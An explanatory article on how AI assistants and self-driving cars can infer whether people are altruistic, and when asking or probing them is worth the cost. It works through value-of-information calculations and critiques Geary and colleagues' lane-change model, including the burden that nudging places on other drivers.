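# When an AI system should ask about a person's values: learning whether people are altruistic or selfish, and the cost of finding out

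## The choice between acting, testing and asking

An AI system that works for or alongside people often has to choose what to do before it knows what they want. A household assistant may not know whether its owner would rather give spare food away or keep it, and a self-driving car cannot tell whether the driver in the next lane is the sort who makes room. The system can act on its best guess, test the person by making a small move that forces a reaction, ask a question, or leave the decision to the person. Research on this choice draws on decision theory (the study of choice under uncertainty), game theory, and psychological work on how people weigh their own gains against other people's.

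Both asking and testing can inconvenience people. A question takes up the owner's time, and a car that edges towards the next lane to see how another driver responds may make that driver brake. The central problem is to weigh how much an answer would help against the time or disruption involved in getting it.

The machine can also be uncertain about different things. It may not know whether an owner who keeps spare food cares little about the neighbours, or cares about them a good deal and simply likes leftovers. It may not know what the request means, since "save the food" could mean freezing it or finding somebody to eat it. A question that settles one of these points can leave the other open.

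### Belief and evidence

Researchers call the machine's probability distribution over what it does not know about the person its *belief*. In the simplest case, an assistant starts out thinking its owner is equally likely to be altruistic or selfish. It updates this belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose altruistic owners take soup to a neighbour in 60% of weeks and selfish owners in 20%, and the assistant sees its owner do this. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability that the owner is altruistic rises to 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The 60% and 20% are a model of how people behave, and if they are wrong, the belief will be wrong too, even if the arithmetic is correct.

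*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. With two possibilities, entropy is highest at even odds, where it is 1 bit. It falls to 0.81 bits when one possibility has a probability of 75%, to 0.47 bits at 90%, and to 0 at certainty.

The soup was luck, since the assistant did nothing to bring it about. Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, call this kind of inference *passive* because the machine draws conclusions from decisions it would have made anyway. Passive inference can stall if the action that looks best draws the same response from every type of person. The response then doesn't change the machine's belief, so the machine keeps choosing the same action and never learns anything. For example,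 an assistant that stores the food every week learns nothing about its owner's altruism if neither altruistic nor selfish owners complain. *Active learning* means choosing an action or a question partly for what it will reveal. It is called *probing* when the machine uses a physical or strategic move, as a car does when it nudges towards a lane.

### A number for concern for others

To hold a belief about a person's altruism, a machine needs a quantity to hold it about. Geary and colleagues use the *altruism coefficient* α, a number from 0 to 1 that reweights what a person gets out of an outcome:

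(1 − α) × own payoff + α × the other's payoff

A person with α = 0 is purely selfish, and a person with α = 1 cares only about the other's payoff. Suppose that storing the food gives the owner 2 and the neighbours nothing, while donating it costs the owner 2 and gives the neighbours 10. An owner with α = 0 values donating at −2 and storing at 2. An owner with α = 0.5 values donating at 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and storing at 0.5 × 2 = 1. The owner prefers donating when α is above 2/7, or about 0.29, so an assistant that has only these two options only needs to know whether its owner's α is above or below that threshold.

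A second scale leaves the person's own payoff at full weight and adds λ times the other's. The economist Francis Edgeworth used this form in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), where he called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. He supposed that two bargainers with more of it would settle closer to the greatest total utility. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, call λ the *altruism level* and give it a wider range. At λ = 1 a person values others' welfare as much as their own, at 0 they ignore it, and at −1 they value harm to others as much as their own gain. The paper calls a person's own payoff, before any concern for others, the *intrinsic reward*. In larger groups it divides λ by the number of other people, so that λ applies to their average reward.

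For two people the scales convert by λ = α/(1 − α), so α = 0.5 is the same as λ = 1. A negative λ can describe spite, which no α between 0 and 1 can, but λ would have to be infinite to describe somebody who cares only about the other person. Game theorists also have other versions. Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer show in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) that several of these are equivalent to their own, in which each player's payoff depends on the total for everybody.

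Psychologists call this trait *social value orientation*, which Ackermann, Fleiss and Murphy (2013) define by the weights a person attaches to their own and others' outcomes. One common test offers nine choices between ways of splitting points with another person. *Wherefore art thou competitors* gives sample options: 480 for each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Under the linear formula, each choice places the chooser in a range of λ. Somebody who takes the even split over 540 and 280 gives up 60 points so that the other gains 200, which makes sense only if λ is above 0.3 (α above about 0.23). Taking 480 and 80 over 540 and 280 gives up the same 60 points to make the other lose 200, which requires λ below −0.3. A machine that infers altruism from behaviour also works back from a choice to the range of weights that would produce it.

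The formula can mislead here because α does not account for dislike of inequality, which may lead a person to choose the even split whatever the total. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) presents a test with extra items that separate this motive from a wish to maximize the total. In the main part of the test, people mark their preferred split on six sliding scales. The score is an angle, calculated by subtracting 50 from both the average amount given to the other person and the average amount kept, then taking the arctangent of the first result divided by the second.

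The mathematical models also use angles, but with a different meaning. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) weights a player's own cost by cos θ and the other player's cost by sin θ, so tan θ equals λ. The tangent of the angle from the sliding scales does not reliably give λ. A person who gives the other the maximum on every item scores 61.39 degrees, which has a tangent of about 1.8, but that person's λ would have no upper limit.

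An AI system can base its starting belief about a person on surveys of this trait. Murphy and colleagues gave 56 people at a European university three different tests with real money at stake. Averaging over the tests, they classed about 59% as prosocial and 35% as individualist. *Future of nature, our future*, which had people imagine the payoffs, reports that 77% of participants in Poland and 83% in Sweden were prosocial on the sliding scales. The starting belief depends a good deal on the population and the test. It is also a weak predictor of any single act. People's angles were stable from one week to the next (a correlation of 0.915), but among 100 other participants the angle had a correlation of only 0.239 with cooperation in a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma.

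### What an answer is worth

There are two ways to score a question before asking it. *Information gain* is the expected fall in entropy, an idea that goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. *Value of information* is how much the answer is expected to improve the best available decision, before subtracting the cost of getting it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out this second measure in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds on both works in a method for deciding when a language-model assistant should ask. The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki illustrates value of information with a sports bet, where the value of knowing the result in advance is the most a gambler would pay a fortune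 teller for it.

In the surplus food example, an altruistic owner values donating at 4 and storing at 1, and a selfish owner values them at −2 and 2. If the two types are equally likely, donating is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 on average and storing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so an assistant that has to act now should store the food. If it knew the owner's type, it would donate for the altruist and store for the selfish owner, for an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The value of information is the difference, 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so a question that reveals the owner's type is worth asking if asking it reduces the owner's payoff by less than 1.5.

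| Probability that the owner is altruistic | Best action now | Worth of acting now | Worth of knowing first | Value of information | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Store | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 57% (4/7) | Either | 1.43 | 3.14 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 75% | Donate | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 90% | Donate | 3.40 | 3.80 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

If the probability that the owner is altruistic is 90%, the assistant would donate without asking. This would be a mistake only if the owner is selfish, in which case the owner would get −2 instead of 2. A 10% chance of losing 4 is an expected loss of 0.4. The value of an answer is the probability that the assistant is about to make a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. It is highest when the probability of altruism is 4/7, where the assistant is indifferent between donating and storing, whereas entropy is highest at even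 odds. If storing is better for both types, for instance because the altruist values it at 5 instead of 1, a truthful answer at even odds still removes a full bit of uncertainty but is worth 0, because the assistant stores the food whatever the owner says.

So far the answer has been perfectly reliable, and real answers are not. Suppose that each type of owner describes themselves correctly 80% of the time. At even odds an answer moves the belief to 80% one way or the other, the assistant follows it, and the average outcome is 2.3, so the question is worth 0.8 where a perfect answer was worth 1.5. At 90% the same question is worth nothing. If the owner claims to be selfish, the probability of altruism falls only to 69%, which is still above 4/7, and the assistant donates regardless. Entropy would still fall by about a tenth of a bit on average, so a machine that scored questions by information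 gain would see some merit in asking. (After that one answer, entropy would in fact go up, from 0.47 bits to 0.89. Information gain is an average over the possible answers.)

*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compares the two kinds of score. For each possible answer, the value-based method calculates how much better the revised plan would do than the old plan, given that answer, and then averages over the answers. (For the food at even odds, an answer of "altruistic" gains 3 and an answer of "selfish" gains 0, so the average is again 1.5.) The other method asks about the situation in which the right action is most uncertain. In a simulated grid of 441 squares, with rewards at places unknown to the machine, the value-based method always did best on the first question. Over five questions it usually stayed ahead, but in one of the four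 settings the other method did better at the fourth and fifth. Both methods pick one question at a time without planning for the next, and the best single question may not be part of the best series.

The best action also depends on the scale used to measure each owner's values. Measured with λ instead of α, the altruistic owner's values double, to 8 for donating and 2 for storing, while the selfish owner's stay the same. Neither owner's preferences have changed, but at even odds donating now averages 3 and storing 2, so the best immediate action switches from storing to donating, and the value of information rises from 1.5 to 2. When a machine averages over different kinds of people, the choice of scale determines how much each kind counts. Observing the owners' choices can't settle which scale is right, because both scales predict the same choices.

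Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" differently, to mean the expected reward after the answer, which would be 3 in the food example at even odds. They then subtract costs and compare the result with the reward of acting at once, so the decision is the same under either definition.

### Whose interests the machine serves

In the food example, the payoffs belong to the owner. Resolving the same uncertainty about the same person can have quite a different value to a machine with other aims.

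A machine may count only its own payoff. In the driving study by Geary and colleagues, the car's own α is 0, and it uses the other driver's α only to predict whether that driver will give way. Suppose a courier firm's van earns 3 if it visits an owner who donates food and loses 1 on a wasted trip. If altruistic owners donate, selfish ones do not, and the two are equally likely, visiting without knowing the owner's type earns 1 on average. Knowing it first raises the average to 1.5, so the answer is worth 0.5 to the firm. This calculation omits the owner's benefit and any trouble the van causes the owner in finding out, so it can recommend a test that is easy for the machine but burdensome for the person.

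An assistant that serves a person has to weigh what that person gains from its learning their values against the burden the learning puts on them. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, describes a machine that must pursue human objectives while uncertain what they are. Researchers formalise this as an *assistance game*, in which human and machine share the human's reward but only the human knows what it is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the same scheme, but subtract from the shared reward the user's cost of reading a question, writing an answer or putting up with a wrong action.

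The neighbours' 10 points also matter in their own right. If the assistant gives everybody's intrinsic reward equal weight, donating scores −2 + 10 = 8 and storing scores 2, whether the owner is altruistic or selfish. The assistant is still uncertain about the owner's altruism, but asking about it is worth 0 because the answer would not change the choice. The assistant must add up only intrinsic rewards, because the altruistic owner's 4 already includes a share of the neighbours' gain, and adding the 10 to it would count the neighbours twice.

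Russell's (2019) slides on machines that serve many humans start from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It says that if people share the same expectations about the future, any policy that cannot be improved for one person without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their preferences. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so equal weights are one choice among many. Russell notes Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much out of every resource that an unweighted sum would be largest if it received everything. He also proposes setting negative altruism, such as sadism or envy, to zero before adding up preferences. To do that, a machine would have to estimate λ and separate it from what the person wants for themselves, even where doing so would not help it predict what the person will do.

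Some designs would fall in between. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, reads Russell as hoping for many machines that each pursue their owner's wishes while being considerate of others. How considerate the assistant is affects whether it should ask. If it gave the neighbours' payoff more than 0.4 times the weight of the owner's, it would donate the food even against a selfish owner's wishes. Below that point, the owner's answer can still decide where the food goes.

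## A car that tests whether another driver will give way

Suppose a self-driving car has to move into the next lane, where another car is almost level with it. It can merge ahead if the other driver slows down; otherwise it has to drop back and merge behind. Autonomous cars have traditionally treated human drivers as moving obstacles, predicting their paths and keeping out of the way. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, call this physically safe but defensive and opaque. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), an earlier study by the same group, shows that a car using this approach merges behind, while a car that predicts how the driver would respond to it merges ahead, relying on the driver to brake.

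Whether a driver brakes to give way depends partly on how much they care about other people's progress, which a self-driving car can't observe directly. The car can watch how they drive and infer it, or it can do something that makes them choose whether to give way.

### Learning by watching

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated drivers' social value orientation from their movements alone. They describe each driver by an angle whose tangent is the altruism level λ. An egoist is at 0°, a prosocial driver at 45° and a pure altruist at 90°, while a competitive driver, who wants to come out ahead of the other, is at −45°. For each candidate angle, their program predicts the path a driver with that angle would take. The closer the predicted path is to the real one, the higher the likelihood the program assigns to that angle.

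The researchers tested the method on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline was a program in which each car treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes, and they set its prediction error at 1. Modelling the drivers as selfish players who respond to each other reduced the error to 0.947. Giving each driver the single angle that fitted best reduced it to 0.821, and updating the angle throughout the merge reduced it to 0.753. About 5 points of the reported 25% improvement therefore come from modelling how drivers respond to each other, rather than from modelling altruism. Compared with the selfish model, the updated angles reduced the error by about 20%.

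The angle the program estimates seems to capture what a driver is doing at the moment at least as much as a lasting trait. In one of the merges, the program rates a driver as egoistic, then as more prosocial a few seconds later when the driver drops back to open a gap, and as egoistic again once the other car is in. On the psychologists' tests, by contrast, people's angles hardly changed from one week to the next. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than drivers already in the lane, though the same person is in both positions on different days. The program's estimate is good enough for predicting the next few seconds, but it would be a poor basis for judging the driver's character.

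A car that only watches also has to wait for an interaction that reveals the other driver's angle. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate stayed vague while the two cars had little effect on each other. It quickly settled on the right value when the self-driving car neared the end of its lane and the other driver had to react, then drifted away again afterwards. Schwarting and colleagues conclude that a car can estimate the angle only if the interaction is "impactful". Here the end of the lane forced the interaction, and a car with plenty of lane left might never learn anything about the other driver.

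Later work has still relied on watching other drivers. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, designed a car that estimates whether the driver behind it in the next lane will yield, and changes lanes once the driver shows signs of doing so. They trained the estimator on 36 conflicts from the same highway, 16 in which the driver yielded and 20 in which the driver passed. They calculate a driver's angle as the arctangent of how far the other vehicle advances divided by how far the driver advances in the same instant. Two drivers moving at the same speed would each get 45°, the score of a prosocial driver, even if neither had noticed the other, and a driver who slows down for any reason will look more altruistic. They also used the angles to help label which drivers had yielded, so their finding that yielding drivers have higher angles is partly a result of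 the labelling.

### Nudging to find out

In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) had the car provoke a reaction from another driver. They studied attention rather than altruism, and assumed that a driver was either attentive or distracted. They learned a model of an ordinary driver from demonstrations in a simulator, then made a distracted version by giving less weight to avoiding collisions. Before each move, the car's program calculates how each kind of driver would respond. It favours moves to which the two would respond differently, because the response will then reduce its uncertainty, measured as entropy, about which kind of driver it faces. It adds this information gain to an ordinary reward for driving well.

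The resulting car nudges into the next lane, brakes slightly in front of the driver behind it, or inches into an intersection. Researchers usually have to write such behaviour by hand, but *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), an overview of this work, says it starts to emerge from the planning itself. In simulation, the nudging car estimated whether drivers were attentive more accurately than a passive car in all three situations, and the passive car sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive. Sadigh and colleagues also ran a study with real people, distracting some of them with cellphones, and report a significant advantage for nudging too.

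These tests are most dangerous when the other driver is distracted, because a distracted driver carries on and gets closer to the car as it edges in, while an attentive one slows down. Sadigh and colleagues kept the ordinary driving reward in the objective partly so that the car would keep avoiding collisions while it probed, and they chose the balance between that reward and probing by experiment. They left open how people would feel about being tested. They claimed only that probing gives better estimates, not that it leads the car to make better decisions overall.

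### A leader, a follower and a range of α

Geary and colleagues apply the same idea to altruism, with the aim of making better decisions. They model the lane change as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader chooses a move assuming that a follower will make whatever reply suits the follower best. The self-driving car is the leader. It can merge ahead, merge behind, or make an exploratory move (a nudge), such as edging towards the lane or switching on its indicator. The other driver can give way or stay ahead. In the table, the first number in each pair is the car's payoff and the second is the other driver's.

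| Car's move | Driver gives way | Driver stays ahead | Driver gives way if α is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 3, −2 | −10, 3 | 5/18 (0.28) |
| Merge behind | 0, −2 | 1, 3 | never |
| Nudge | 2, 0 | −1, 3 | 1/2 |

The thresholds come from the altruism coefficient. If the car tries to merge ahead, giving way is worth (1 − α) × (−2) + α × 3 to the driver, and staying ahead is worth (1 − α) × 3 + α × (−10). Giving way is worth more when α is above 5/18. As long as giving way helps the car, the threshold is always

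what giving way costs the driver ÷ (what it costs the driver + what it gains the car)

When the car tries to merge ahead, the driver loses 5 by giving way and the car gains 13, so the threshold for α is 5/18. When the car nudges, the loss and the gain are both 3, so the threshold is 1/2. A driver whose α is 0.4 would ignore a nudge but make room for a merging car, because refusing the merge would leave the car much worse off than ignoring the nudge would.

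The car starts by treating every α from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and each reaction from the driver can narrow the range. If the driver gives way to a nudge, α must be between 1/2 and 1. If the driver ignores the nudge, α is below 1/2, and an attempt to merge ahead would show whether it is above or below 5/18.

A car that simply maximises its expected payoff merges behind, which is worth 1 for certain. A nudge is worth 0.5, and merging ahead is worth 13/18 × 3 + 5/18 × (−10) = −0.61 on average. Every driver, however selfish or generous, stays ahead when the car merges behind, so the range never narrows and the car keeps merging behind even generous drivers.

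### Paying the car to learn

The usual remedy is to add a bonus for learning to the expected payoff. Geary and colleagues compare a car with no bonus to cars with one of two kinds of bonus. The first is information gain, as in Sadigh's work. Geary and colleagues calculate entropy with natural logarithms, so a full bit of information counts as 0.69.

The second kind is their own proposal, *expected reward gain*. For a given belief, they calculate the car's expected payoff from each possible move and add up these payoffs. The bonus for a move is the amount by which they expect this total to change, up or down, after the driver responds. They reason that the bonus should depend on how much the missing information matters rather than how much is missing.

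They illustrate the difference with a small game in which the leader chooses between a bold move and a mild one. With the bold move, the leader gets 5 if the follower cooperates and −2 if not. With the mild move, the leader gets 1 if the follower cooperates and 0 if not. The follower cooperates with the bold move if α is above 5/12 and with the mild move only if α is above 5/6. If the leader tries the bold move and the follower cooperates, the leader knows that the bold move will yield 5 every time. The mild move could still show whether α is above 5/6, but the leader has no reason to find out, because that move never yields more than 1.

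Information gain doesn't reflect this. The mild move's bonus is 0.45 at the start of the game and rises to 0.60 after the bold move has succeeded, because 5/6 now divides the remaining range more evenly. Expected reward gain instead falls from 1.25 to 0.41. Geary and colleagues call this property *information sufficiency*, meaning that the incentive to explore fades once further information stops being useful.

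Expected reward gain also has the advantage of being in the same units as the payoffs, so it grows with them. Multiplying every payoff in the lane change by 10 wouldn't change the drivers' thresholds. But a nudge would then be worth 5 plus an information bonus of 0.69, compared with 10 for merging behind, so a car using information gain would stop nudging unless somebody also adjusted the weight on its bonus.

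### Two simulated drivers

Geary and colleagues then put the three cars into a simulated lane change. Each run lasted six seconds, and the car replanned every 0.2 seconds. It could not directly see whether the other driver had decided to give way, so it updated its belief gradually from the other car's movements. The researchers tried two drivers, one with an α of 0.2 and one with 0.9.

The selfish driver (α = 0.2) would never let the car in. Without a bonus, the car merged behind at once. With a bonus for information gain, it nudged, concluded that α was below 1/2, and merged behind. With a bonus for expected reward gain, it nudged and reached the same conclusion, but then tried to merge ahead, because only this could show whether α was between 5/18 and 1/2. When the driver didn't make room, the car went back to nudging and then merged behind. Geary and colleagues see the extra attempt as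 an advantage because it was the only behaviour that completely ruled out the better outcome.

The generous driver (α = 0.9) would have let any of the cars in, but the car without a bonus again merged behind immediately. The car with information gain nudged, and the driver slowed down to make room. The car was briefly in front but then merged behind. Only the car with expected reward gain kept nudging until it was confident enough to merge ahead.

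Geary and colleagues attribute the odd result for information gain to the nudge's shrinking bonus. At the start, the nudge scores 1.19 including its bonus, only slightly more than the 1 for merging behind. As the car learns about α, it has less left to learn from nudging, so the bonus shrinks. The nudge's expected payoff rises, but by less than the bonus falls, so its score drops below 1 and the car merges behind instead. The car never becomes confident enough to risk merging ahead.

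Geary and colleagues' own payoffs don't support this. The table gives the score of each move before the nudge and after each reply, assuming the reply is unmistakable. They report the three information-gain scores before the nudge, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

| What the car knows | Move | No bonus | Information gain | Expected reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Merge ahead | −0.61 | −0.02 | 5.44 |
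| | Merge behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Nudge | 0.50 | 1.19 | 5.61 |
| Driver gave way (α above 1/2) | Merge ahead | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| | Merge behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Nudge | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Driver ignored the nudge (α below 1/2) | Merge ahead | −4.22 | −3.54 | 2.20 |
| | Merge behind | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Nudge | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

After the driver gives way, merging ahead is best under all three objectives. The same holds if the car becomes confident only gradually. As the probability that α is above 1/2 rises from 50%, the nudge's score rises from 1.19, because its expected payoff grows faster than its bonus shrinks. At about 80%, the nudge and merging ahead both score 1.9, and beyond that merging ahead scores higher. Merging behind scores 1 throughout. On these payoffs, the car with information gain should have merged ahead of the generous driver.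 It didn't, but the reason may be how the program read the other car's movements more than the bonus, so the run is weaker evidence against information gain.

The evidence is thin because it consists of single simulated runs, with payoffs that the researchers set by hand and a "driver" program that behaved just as the car's model assumed. Neither simulated driver had an α between 5/18 and 1/2, the only range in which trying to merge ahead after a failed nudge could be worthwhile. The manuscript carries the header of AAMAS 2022, a conference on multi-agent systems, but AAMAS's *Author Index* lists neither Geary nor Gouk.

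### What the nudge is worth

Geary and colleagues do not calculate how much the car gains in later decisions from what it learns, but their payoffs are enough to calculate this. The calculations that follow are not theirs.

Suppose the car will deal with the same driver for two rounds. Merging behind twice earns 1 + 1 = 2. If the car nudges first, it earns 0.5 on average in that round. In the second round, it merges ahead and earns 3 if the driver gave way, and otherwise merges behind and earns 1. The two cases are equally likely, so the second round earns 2 on average and the total is 2.5, which is more than the car earns by merging behind twice. The value of the information is 1, because knowing how the driver responded raises the average for the second round from 1 to 2. This exceeds the 0.5 that the car gives up by nudging instead of merging behind in the first round.

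After a failed nudge, the driver's α is somewhere between 0 and 1/2. The probability that it is below 5/18, in which case the driver will refuse to let the car merge ahead, is 5/9. Trying to merge ahead therefore has an expected value of 4/9 × 3 + 5/9 × (−10) = −4.22, which is 5.22 less than the value of 1 for merging behind. If the attempt succeeds, the car can also merge ahead in later rounds and get 3 instead of 1. Since the probability of success is 4/9, the average gain is 0.89 for each further round, and it would take six further rounds to make up the loss.

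Whether six is a lot depends on what counts as a round. If a round is a whole lane change, the car would have to meet the same driver six more times. If it is a single step of the simulation, six rounds take 1.2 seconds, but then it is hard to see why one step of a reckless merge should carry a penalty of 10. Either way, the bonus does not depend on how many rounds are left. A car using expected reward gain would make the attempt even in the last round, when it could no longer use the information.

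The problem with expected reward gain is that it adds up the payoffs of all the moves. The car will make only one of them, so information is useful only if it improves the best one. After the failed nudge, the best move is to merge behind, with a payoff of 1. If an attempt to merge ahead showed that α was below 5/18, merging behind would still be best, with the same payoff, and the car would have gained nothing by finding out. But the total over all three moves would fall from −4.22 to −10, because merging ahead would look even worse than before. Expected reward gain counts this fall of 5.78 as a reason to find out. Rises and falls in the total cancel out on average, because the car's present belief is already an average over the possible replies. The bonus is above zero only because it treats falls as rises. For the attempt to merge ahead, the bonus is 6.42, which raises the score from −4.22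 to 2.20, above the 1 for merging behind.

The same flaw appears on a smaller scale in the game with the bold and mild moves. Once the leader knows that the bold move has a payoff of 5, nothing it could learn from the mild move would change its choice, so the information is worth 0. Expected reward gain still values it at 0.41, because the total includes the mild move's own payoff, which the reply would change. The mistake does no harm there, since 0.41 is far too small to make the leader give up a payoff of 5. The measure has information sufficiency by the definition above, because the incentive fades. But it doesn't fade to zero, and in the lane change the remaining incentive is large enough to send the car into a gap that probably isn't there.

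In another of their examples, the leader nudges when it shouldn't. The leader has a safe move that gives a reward of 2 whatever the follower's α is, because every follower would reply to it in the same way. (The text also gives this reward as 1, but the payoff table gives 2.) A nudge gives 1 if α is above 1/3 and −1 otherwise, and a risky move gives 3 if α is above 7/15 and −5 otherwise. With expected reward gain, the nudge scores 4.07, the risky move 3.96 and the safe move 2, so the leader nudges. But even if the nudge goes well, the risky move then gives only 1.4 on average, so the safe move is still the best next choice. Over two rounds, nudging and then playing safe gives an average total of 2.33, while playing safe twice gives 4. A longer game could justify the nudge as a step towards trying the risky move, but here too the bonus is the same however long the game lasts.

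Replacing the total over all the moves with the expected payoff of the best move fixes this problem and turns the bonus into the value of information. In the lane change, the nudge would then score 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 at the start, more than merging behind (1) or merging ahead (0.83). The car would nudge once and then act on how the other driver responds. If the nudge failed, merging ahead would score −3.33, so the car would merge behind. This version looks only one decision ahead, and later work has developed more careful rules for when to stop testing.

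Reducing the weight on the bonus would also help. Geary and colleagues used a weight of 1 and expected their measure to depend less on this weight, because the measure is in the same units as the payoffs. A weight of 0.5 would produce the sensible behaviour just described, while at 1.2 the car would try to merge ahead without nudging first.

A program that planned several moves ahead would need no bonus, because it would value information by its effect on later moves. Sadigh and colleagues described this version of the problem, where part of the situation is hidden and the car plans around what it may find out, but considered it too hard to solve in practice. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) returns to this version, adapting the set of situations and actions under consideration so that a car can change lanes in real time in a realistic driving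 simulator.

Planning further ahead helps only if the payoffs are right, however. If the car had four rounds with the same driver, trying to merge ahead immediately would have an average payoff of 6.72, slightly more than the 6.5 from nudging first. These payoffs allow a few easy merges to make up for a reckless one, which few passengers would accept.

### When both drivers think they lead

All of this assumes that the other driver lets the car lead. If two cars ran the same program, each would plan as the leader and predict that the other would give way. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk, 2021) calls this problem *conflict*. Unless the drivers can communicate, it may end in an accident or in a stalemate in which each believes the other is in the wrong.

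In the paper on active learning, Geary and colleagues add two things to deal with this. The first is a standard set of payoffs that both drivers could work out. A driver gets −1 for an accident they are responsible for, 1 for reaching their goal and 0 otherwise. If the car merges ahead and the other driver gives way, the car gets 1 and the driver gets 0. If the driver tries to stay ahead instead, they crash, both are to blame and both get −1. A follower with these payoffs will always give way, however selfish they are, because 0 is better than −1. A car that assumes it is the leader will therefore always merge ahead, and it will be wrong about any driver who also expects to lead.

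The second addition allows for this. When the car's own α is 0, conflict can cause a breakdown only if the other driver's α is below 1/2. The car therefore calculates the payoff of each move twice, once for a driver who follows and once for a driver who leads. It then averages the two, weighting the payoff for a driver who leads by the probability that α is below 1/2. At the start this probability is 1/2, so merging ahead is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. As the car becomes surer that α is above 1/2, the value rises towards 1. In the simulations the revised car always nudged first. It then gave way to the driver who meant to lead and merged ahead of the one who didn't.

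The model now uses α to represent both whether drivers care about others and whether they think it is their turn. These can differ, since a considerate driver may be sure of having the right of way and a selfish one may accept that they don't have it. The fix treats every driver with a low α as somebody who expects to lead. This is cautious with selfish drivers, but it leaves the car at risk from generous ones who think it is their turn. The simulation didn't really test the fix, because for technical reasons the program always moved the other car as if it were following. The standard payoffs also make a surprisingly high risk of a crash acceptable. A crash subtracts only as much from the car's payoff as getting ahead adds, so if its alternative is worth 0, the car should accept any risk of a crash below 50%.

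### The driver on the receiving end

No human driver took part in these tests of active learning. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* included experiments with people, and its model of altruism matched their decisions better than earlier game-theoretic models of driving. This lends some support to describing drivers by how much weight they give to others, but it doesn't show that a car can infer that weight from a driver's reaction to a nudge. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, a 2024 study of how pairs of people negotiate a merge, points out that game-theoretic models assume rational drivers who maximise their utility. Such a model will misinterpret the reactions of people who are startled or misjudge a gap.

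The car could misjudge even a perfectly rational driver. In the hand-set payoffs, a driver who refuses to let the car merge ahead gets 3, the same as if the car had stayed out of the way. The near miss doesn't lower the driver's payoff, so the only reason to give way is concern for the car. Real drivers don't want to be hit. If refusing gave the driver −10, as it does the car, even a driver with an α of 0 would give way, because the −2 from giving way is better than −10. The car would then mistake the driver's caution for generosity, and it might later rely on that generosity in a situation where the driver had nothing to fear.

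Giving way to the nudge reduces the driver's payoff from 3 to 0. Half of all drivers would give way at the start, so the average loss is 1.5. The car's calculation leaves out this loss because its own α is 0, and the nudge benefits only the car. If the car gave the driver's payoff the same weight as its own, merging behind would be worth 1 + 3 = 4, and no other outcome in the table adds up to more than 2. Once the driver's payoff has more than 0.4 times the weight of the car's own, merging behind is the best choice even with a driver who is certain to make room, so the car has no reason to find out who would.

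## Which test to choose and when to stop testing

A car that tests other drivers has to choose a test and decide when to stop. Geary and colleagues' measure can reward a test whose answer no longer matters. Two papers from 2026 address these decisions. In one, a self-driving car gets a reward for probing another driver, and the reward disappears as the car becomes sure about that driver. In the other, a leader picks the moves that reveal most about a follower's payoffs.

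### A reward that fades as the car learns

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, describe the other driver by a single number, θ, which runs from cooperative to aggressive. The car's belief about θ is a normal distribution, and the car updates its mean and variance ten times a second as it watches the other vehicle. They then define *clarity* as

clarity = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of θ)

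A variance of 1 gives a clarity of 0.5, and clarity approaches 1 as the variance approaches 0.

At every step the car plans several seconds ahead and picks the plan with the lowest total cost. A plan's cost rises if the car strays from its preferred speed, accelerates or brakes hard, falls short of its goal or comes too close to a collision. Wang and colleagues add a penalty equal to a weight times (1 − clarity), so the car favours moves that will reveal something about the other driver. The penalty shrinks as the car learns. Suppose each observation adds 1 to the inverse of the variance. If clarity starts at 0.5, the first observation raises it to 0.67 and the second to 0.75, but once it reaches 0.90, another observation raises it only to 0.91. The car therefore gives up less and less to learn, and nobody has to set a stopping point.

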